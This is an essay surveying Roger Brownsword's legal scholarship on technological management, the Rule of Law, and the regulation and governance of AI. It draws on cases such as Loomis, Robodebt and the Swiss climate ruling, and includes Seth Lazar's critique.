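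*From Erewhon to AlphaGo* adds that people can stop exercising moral judgement even when technology leaves all their options open. The title refers to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, whose characters destroy their machines for fear of what they might become, and to the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Brownsword asks whether respect for human dignity requires a halt to the development of smart machines. One of his examples, taken from Hildebrandt, is Diana, a fictional sales representative whose digital assistant organises her life. She can safely use it as a "critical friend" on moral questions, but if she habitually leaves her dilemmas to it, she stops exercising her own judgement.

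He is less worried about a driverless car choosing whom to hit. If the community has debated and agreed on how the car should behave, people have made the moral decision even though nobody is driving. He considers giving passengers an override so that they could still do the wrong thing, but admits that this looks like "a hostage to fortune". In the end he would keep the machines, monitor their effect on the commons and limit what some of them can do, since a digital assistant that gives moral advice, for example, may have "one functionality too many".

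Locks, an old example of prevention, are awkward for this argument. Brownsword grants that they have not ruined moral community, and that people may still have plenty of other occasions for virtue. He answers that prevention, like heat, is a matter of degree, and that we are not comfortable at every temperature. But he offers no way to tell when prevention begins to crowd out moral reasons, and leaves each community to judge for itself.

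Some of the losses are easier to identify because they affect public life as well as individual virtue. In *Law, liberty and technology* (2019), an introduction to a set of papers on criminal justice and smart machines, Brownsword and Harel point out that, besides the loss of civil disobedience, we would lose the frequent breaches that can show a prohibition to be too burdensome. Many people think graffiti should be a crime but would be sorry to lose Banksy. Brownsword and Harel also suggest that punishing theft may teach people to respect each other's property in a way that making theft impossible would not. They present this last point only as arguable, and it would need evidence about how people learn.

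In the same collection, Beyleveld and Brownsword borrow an example from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov. Rosa Parks could refuse to give up her seat on a segregated bus because the driver had to move the boundary of the white section as the bus filled up. A bus with sensors and facial recognition would have prevented her from sitting there at all. Beyleveld and Brownsword conclude that prevention should probably be a last resort where people can reasonably doubt that a measure protects the generic conditions.

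Beyleveld and Brownsword do not extend the moral-agency argument to every case. In 2017 attackers drove vehicles into pedestrians on Westminster Bridge and London Bridge, and moral dialogue with an offender could not have helped those already dead. Barriers deprive law-abiding drivers of a chance to show that they comply for moral reasons, but this seems a small loss. Beyleveld and Brownsword think people can keep their sense of obligation if the community tries to explain what the barriers are for. On this view, the argument limits how a community uses technological management but does not rule it out.

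Brownsword has not settled how far the limit extends. In 2006 he considered using technology to prevent only the gravest harms. In 2019 he raised a nearly opposite possibility, which he called "possibly counter-intuitive": a community might keep rules and human officials for the most serious crimes because these matter most to moral development. The 2017 paper distinguishes "restricted moralists", who can accept a technical fix that protects people's existence or agency, from "unrestricted moralists", who want people to do right freely even in those cases. Brownsword does not choose between them, but the attacks on the London bridges are a reason to prefer the restricted view, since it is hard to ask pedestrians to bear the risk of such attacks for the sake of drivers' moral development.

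### Applying the Rule of Law to design

Even a design that leaves the commons intact can be an abuse of power. Brownsword understands the Rule of Law as a compact under which officials stay within authorised limits and citizens respect what officials do within them. This rules out irresponsible conduct by citizens as well as arbitrary government. He thinks the compact should cover technological management because a regulator who removes people's options exercises power over them just as a legislator does, and often less visibly. He quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes's remark that power is "at its most effective when least observable". Citizens have fewer chances to disobey a design, but they can still respect it, presumably by not tampering with it.

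Brownsword proposes eight conditions. He ties the first three explicitly to his three tiers, and the rest fit into the scheme roughly as follows.

| Tier | Conditions for using technological management |
|---|---|
| **The commons** | It must not compromise the conditions for human social existence. |
| **Fundamental values** | It must be consistent with the values that define the community. |
| **Balance of interests** | The public must be able to debate it openly. Regulators must keep to the agreed limits. Somebody must be accountable when it goes wrong. It must restrict people no more than the equivalent rule would. It must not trick or trap them. |
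| **All three** | Private use must meet the same principles and be open to public scrutiny. |

The condition about the equivalent rule guards against technology restricting more than the rule would. The digital locks that Tomíšek missed in *Law 3.0* illustrate the problem. Copyright law commonly lets a critic reproduce a short extract for a review, but a lock that blocks all copying prevents this as well as piracy. Under Brownsword's condition, the lock would have to allow whatever copying the law allows.

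The ban on trapping people follows from what they learn in a managed environment. If cars normally cannot enter closed streets, drivers will assume that any street they can enter is open. If the system fails and lets a car through, the city should not fine a driver who relied on it in good faith.

Public scrutiny matters because companies and individuals, like public authorities, can remove people's options. Suppose a landlord installs a lock that shuts tenants out as soon as their rent is late. The limits that would apply to a public authority also apply to this lock, even if the landlord owns the door. Brownsword and Harel, who worry about private policing, similarly hold that decisions affecting people's liberty should be made in the public's name as well as in its interest.

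Some of these conditions demand more than others. Brownsword requires only that a package of measures chosen after a public debate should not be so unreasonable that no rational regulator could adopt it in good faith. Many poor designs would pass that test, so people would have to rely more on the conditions about scope, trapping and accountability.

### What he asks of courts

Brownsword expects courts to enforce these limits, and he calls the way of thinking this requires "new coherentism". New coherentists ask first whether a measure, whatever its form, is compatible with the commons, and then whether it fits the community's own values and authorised procedures, rather than checking a decision against existing doctrine. This moves coherence from private law, where lawyers have valued it most, into public and constitutional law.

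Privacy is an example of the difference this would make. Many scholars think that what counts as private depends on context, so hospitals and social networks may follow different norms. Brownsword accepts this for ordinary interests in information, which a community can balance against other things. But if people need some privacy to develop and act as agents at all, that part belongs to the commons, and neither an individual's consent nor a majority vote can give it away, except to protect a more important part of the commons. A court would therefore have to decide which kind of privacy was at stake before doing any balancing.

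The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar question in April 2024, when it ruled that Switzerland had breached the right to private life by failing to deal adequately with climate change. The majority held that this right includes effective protection from serious harm caused by the climate. Brownsword thinks it should have said that the right is "predicated" on a foundational right to such protection. This distinction is clear in theory, but it might not have helped the Court. A dissenting judge accused the majority of creating a new right, which would have been harder to answer if the majority had openly relied on something outside the Convention's text.

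Ideally, Brownsword would have courts refer questions about the foundational conditions to separate institutions that act as stewards of those conditions. In 2017 he proposed international agencies to monitor how smart machines affect the commons, and national commissions to help each community decide on what terms to accept the machines. He conceded that such international agencies might be "an impossible dream". Until stewards exist, he would let anyone raise these questions before any governing body, including a court whose mandate covers only its own community's fundamental values.

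## Applying the ideas to AI

Brownsword considers AI both as something to regulate and as a tool for regulators. Rules for AI have to allow useful innovation without exposing people to unacceptable risks. Regulators who use AI have to decide which official tasks a machine may take over and which choices it may remove.

### Rules for AI

In *AI and governance*, Beyleveld and Brownsword (2025) compare the European Union's AI Act with the British government's approach. The Act is relatively precautionary: it sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few outright and puts the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. Britain calls its approach "pro-innovation" and relies on flexible soft-law principles that existing regulators apply in their own fields. Both regimes aim at an "ecosystem of trust", and the EU also insists that AI should be "human-centric". Beyleveld and Brownsword expect politicians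 to set the basic framework, courts to check it against the community's fundamental values, and bioethicists to help explain what trust and human-centricity require.

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has examined the regulation of AI. Murphy's *AI, Regulation, and Human Rights* describes the committee's conclusions under the heading "patchy and confused?"

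In *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma*, Brownsword (2024) describes the precedents cited on each side of this debate. Supporters of light regulation cite the internet, which developed under few rules, while supporters of precaution cite thalidomide, a lightly regulated drug that caused severe birth defects. Brownsword thinks the internet is a poor argument for light regulation, given the problems that have since become apparent. But he thinks each community may choose between the two approaches, provided that it protects the foundational conditions first.

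Brownsword finds this proviso missing from the Framework Convention on AI, published in May 2024 by the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights. The convention's main purpose is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it creates no new human rights. He complains that it protects the rights communities already recognise without naming the conditions people need to claim any right. Someone who feared that AI threatened human existence would therefore have to argue from privacy, data protection or some other recognised right. He would add these foundational conditions to the statement of purpose and to the article on remedies, so that people could seek a remedy for damage to them.

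The Swiss climate case is an example of arguing from privacy. The applicants, who complained especially about summer heat, won under the right to private life. Brownsword accepts that the Court was entitled to decide the question, because he thinks every court has a "residual jurisdiction" over the foundational conditions, whatever its ordinary powers. Without stewards, a court arguably has a responsibility to both hear and decide such a question. He would have linked the right to life to protection of the environment, and the right to private life to protection of agency.

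No treaty confers this jurisdiction. It depends on the same argument as the top tier of his scheme, so a judge who rejects that argument has no reason to accept the jurisdiction. The Swiss case also somewhat weakens his criticism of the convention, because the applicants won without any mention of foundational conditions. A claimant who feared AI might have more trouble with evidence than with finding the right article. The Swiss applicants could point to heat that people had already felt, but a judge asked to stop a dangerous AI project would have to assess a catastrophe that had not happened. Brownsword cites E. E. Johnson, who thought in 2009 that courts should rule on a request to stop the Large Hadron Collider in case it created a black hole, however difficult the science. This is a reason for judges not to avoid the question, but it doesn't establish how much risk would justify an injunction.

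### A national reviewer and international stewards

Brownsword would prefer that courts not be the first to deal with new technologies. When a technology first comes up in a lawsuit, judges usually have neither the resources nor the mandate to assess its risks. He observed in 2019 that in Britain it is largely a matter of chance who reviews a new technology and how. The committee of inquiry on in vitro fertilisation is a much-praised example of such a review, but it never became the standard procedure, and the process took most of a decade.

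Driverless car accidents illustrate the problem. A judge applying the ordinary law of negligence will look for somebody who failed to take reasonable care, although nobody was driving and the failure may have no simple cause. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim against whoever was at fault. Brownsword prefers this kind of solution and thinks legislators should ideally choose one only after an independent body has informed the public and encouraged debate.

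That body would check that a new technology did not harm the commons, try to direct it towards the most urgent needs, and help the community decide what kind of society it wanted to be. Brownsword thought the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the British government announced in 2017, might serve as a model. In *Governance, AI and consumers*, Brownsword (2024) also calls for the systematic gathering of "regulatory intelligence", meaning evidence of what does and does not work.

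The foundational conditions cross borders, so he wants international stewards as well. He would keep them independent of politicians, who tend to think in the short term. He would also limit their mission to protecting these conditions, because international agencies with several aims often put trade first. He acknowledges that the stewards might fail, because superpowers can block international measures and follow their own rules, and rogue states ignore the rules altogether. Stewards from law-abiding states might ask the right questions and still be unable to secure compliance.

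This partly answers Tomíšek, who found the proposal for an international body almost naive. Brownsword knows the obstacles, but he responds that supporters must win a battle for "hearts and minds". This is a serious weakness for AI, because the leading developers are in the United States and China, which could refuse to cooperate.

### Discontent with law and attachment to people

Using AI to regulate raises what Brownsword calls a dilemma. People are discontented with law, largely because humans make and apply it, but they still want humans to govern them. In his 2024 article he traces the discontent to three causes: human failings, rules that people can dispute or break, and the variety of views in modern societies, which means that whatever lawmakers decide will disappoint somebody.

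His fictional golf club, Westways, illustrates the first two causes. When some members drive their carts onto the greens, the club makes a rule against it and fines offenders. Some members then treat the fine as the price of driving there. The club installs cameras, but they miss parts of the course and also catch players cheating with their balls, which nobody had intended. Old Joe, who watches the monitors, will ignore offences in exchange for a couple of beers. Finally the club modifies the carts so that they sound an alert near a green and stop if the driver ignores it. This works by taking the decision away from both the members and Joe, so as the club's tools deal more directly with the causes of discontent, people play a smaller part in governing it.

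The modified cart does not address the third cause. A member who thinks carts should be allowed on the greens will dislike the new cart at least as much as the old rule. Although AI can make enforcement more reliable, it cannot settle disagreements about what to enforce. In *Technology, Humans, and Discontent with the Law*, Brownsword (2024) recognises that new technologies can provoke further discontent as well as ease it, and he ends by discussing people's ambivalence about the choice.

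The usual response is that AI should be "human-centric". An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019 based this idea on human dignity and the special moral status of human beings. Brownsword initially suggests that human-centric AI would not harm or degrade people, would serve human purposes, and would leave the final decision to people. These requirements can conflict, since a person making the final decision may do more harm than the machine would have. He adds that human-centricity should include protecting the foundational conditions, which is a deeper commitment than the EU may have realised.

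One of his examples shows how hard the idea is to define. In 2019 a doctor at a California hospital told a patient, Ernest Quintana, that he would soon die, speaking to him through a screen on a robot. His family were shocked. Brownsword suggests that a community committed to dignity might recognise a right to hear bad news from another human being. Quintana did hear it from a human being, but the family presumably wanted somebody in the room. A rule that only kept a human in charge would not have required that.

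### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that machines make alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Brownsword calls this a "red line" and thinks that bad experiences with automation may keep it in place for some time. He mentions two scandals. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly pursued thousands of families. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly across the year to calculate what they had been overpaid, and demanded money that many of them did not owe.

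The red line is weaker than it sounds. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. It also applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the Dutch case, officials reviewed the claims that the algorithm had flagged, but their review did little for the families because they did not know why the claims had been flagged and had no good way to question the result.

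The same worry arises when AI assists a judge. In *State of Wisconsin v Loomis* (2016), a man denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to lesser charges. A risk-assessment tool called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend, and the judge took this into account when refusing probation. The state's supreme court found no breach of due process, and its chief justice explained that judges may "consider" such a score but may not "rely" on it. Brownsword thinks this distinction echoes the EU's human-centric approach, but he wonders whether judges can keep a critical distance from their tools. It would be very hard to tell from the sentence alone whether a judge had relied on the score or only considered it.

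Machines can also replace the judge. eBay's automated system handles millions of disputes a year, and China has internet courts that use AI for matters such as online sales. Brownsword warns against treating adjudication as prediction. A program might predict how a judge would apply an agreed rule to agreed facts, but judges also have to find the facts, choose the rule and interpret disputed concepts. He thinks automation would be easiest to accept for minor regulatory offences, where the prosecution does not have to prove intent and the usual penalty is a fine.

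Judges in common law countries are also expected to give reasons, and a description of an algorithm's workings is no substitute. Brownsword asks, without answering, whether it would be enough for a second AI to write the kind of judgment a human would have written. Such a judgment could be clear and persuasive without describing how the first system reached its decision, and the losing party would then be appealing against reasons that had played no part in it. In 2024 he expected that for some time people would limit automation mainly to what machines could do reliably, and that human-centricity would become a real constraint only as machines grew much smarter. That seems right, since following the principle requires little sacrifice while the human is also the better judge.

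Driverless cars make the trade-off easier to see. Brownsword considers a human override that would let passengers respond to emergencies, such as a rescue, and make hard moral choices. He acknowledges doubts about how much human intervention can achieve when machines are known to perform better. If the car is the safer driver, the override gives the passenger more control but increases the risk to pedestrians, who have no say when the passenger uses it. A community could reasonably accept that risk for a rescue, but a general right to take the wheel is harder to justify.

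Smart contracts and profiling both weaken consent. Regulators at first assumed that people could protect their own data by agreeing or refusing to let others process it. Brownsword notes that internet users instead came to click their agreement mechanically, so their consent was not really free or informed. Under a smart contract, a customer who objects later may be unable to withhold payment. Profiling weakens consent further, because a company can draw conclusions about one person from data that other people agreed to share. Brownsword proposes relying less on individual consent and more on managing risk, either by rules about reasonable business practice or by design.

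### From law to governance

Since about 2023 Brownsword has started from governance, whereas lawyers usually start from the law and ask how it applies to a new technology. He treats law as one "governance project" among several, along with ethics, religion, markets and software. In *Law, Technology and Governance*, Brownsword (2026) divides these projects into normative ones, non-normative ones and hybrids that use rules and tools together.

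Some of this is a change of vocabulary, because his idea of the regulatory environment already covered social norms and design as well as legal rules. The larger change is that he now judges all these projects by a single standard of good governance. Under this standard, those who govern must act with integrity and not put efficiency before legitimacy, while the governed should respect honest efforts to govern well and protest only in ways that leave the foundational conditions intact. A further book, *The Evolution of Law, Regulation and Technology* (2027), presents a "jurisprudence of governance" as the next phase of the field.

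In 2025 Brownsword also cited *Generative AI and the Rule of Law* as forthcoming from Oxford University Press. It is a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI* (2026), edited by Hacker, Engel, Hammer and Mittelstadt. A bookseller listed the hardback for about 25 August 2026, so it should now be in print.

### Lazar's objection

Seth Lazar, a political philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks Brownsword's earlier work gave law too central a place. In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world where software makes every forbidden act impossible. Its residents cannot hit one another, steal virtual property or send a message that breaks the designers' rules. Meta's virtual world already has a small feature of this kind, a boundary around each user's personal space. Brownsword had written that the concept of legal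 authority would be redundant in such a world. Lazar agrees, but points out that the residents could still ask what gave the designers the right to govern them.

Lazar asks what any power is for, how its holders use it and who has the right to hold it. Good answers to the first two questions do not settle the third. Facebook's Oversight Board, for example, often reaches reasonable decisions by careful procedures, but it has authority only because the company chose to create it. Lazar makes a similar point about companies that train language models to follow good values. The companies choose the principles and the model weighs them, while its users have little ability to hold anyone to account.

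On procedure, Lazar argues that law has two "accidental virtues". It has to be public, because people cannot follow rules they have never heard of, and people can resist it, because they are able to disobey. Software that prevents disobedience works just as well if its rules are secret, so its designers would have to deliberately make the rules public and leave room for resistance. Lazar concludes that principles of legality are only one expression of deeper values, suited to one technology of government. In his view, Brownsword treated legality as basic and then asked how well technology could satisfy it.

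Brownsword replied in a 2025 footnote that in *Rethinking Law, Regulation and Technology* (2022) he had assumed a conventional, state-centred view of law for the sake of argument, to see how far legality and the Rule of Law could be reworked for technological tools. He now regards that book as the end of an earlier stage, and says that starting from governance brings him "very close" to Lazar.

Lazar and Brownsword nearly agree about where to start, but they disagree about values. Lazar holds that the authority to govern must come from the community through democratic procedures, because people are equals and should decide together how to live. Brownsword's foundational conditions are meant to be neutral between people's values, and he leaves each community to decide how much democracy matters to it. An unelected ruler who kept the peace, respected planetary boundaries and left people free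 to direct their own lives might therefore meet Brownsword's universal requirements, but would still have no right to govern on Lazar's view.

### AI outside any governance

These arguments all concern people who accept some form of governance, but Brownsword also worries about those who accept none. He fears that, as respect for law declines, new technologies will give powerful tools to "outlaws" who see no stake in civilised life continuing. He connects this with the existential threat that has troubled some leading AI developers. In *Law's Imperfect Governance*, Brownsword (2025) contrasts this danger with the opposite one, that people who turn to technology to repair law's failings will diminish human agency.

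It is difficult to guard against both. People who reject all governance will not follow rules, so the obvious defence is a hard measure, such as an AI system that cannot help anyone make a weapon. That measure would also restrict everyone else, though Brownsword's "restricted moralists" could accept it because human existence is at stake. It would also fail against outlaws who could build or alter their own systems. Rules would still be needed for the companies and states that supply the models and the computing power.

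Brownsword thinks people who study these dangers overlook what lawyers can contribute. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's own inventions could now destroy it or cause a collapse from which it could not recover. Ord lists the disciplines needed to understand and reduce such risks, from physics and biology to moral philosophy and international relations, but he omits law, regulation and governance, which Brownsword writes "cannot be right."

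Brownsword admits that Ord discusses international legal measures towards the end of the book, so the complaint is more about a list than about Ord's proposals. The list also includes political science, which studies governance. But Brownsword is mainly trying to persuade other lawyers that preventing catastrophe is part of their work. He wants law schools to spend less time training students to think like doctrinal lawyers and more time on why governance by law matters, even though it is imperfect.
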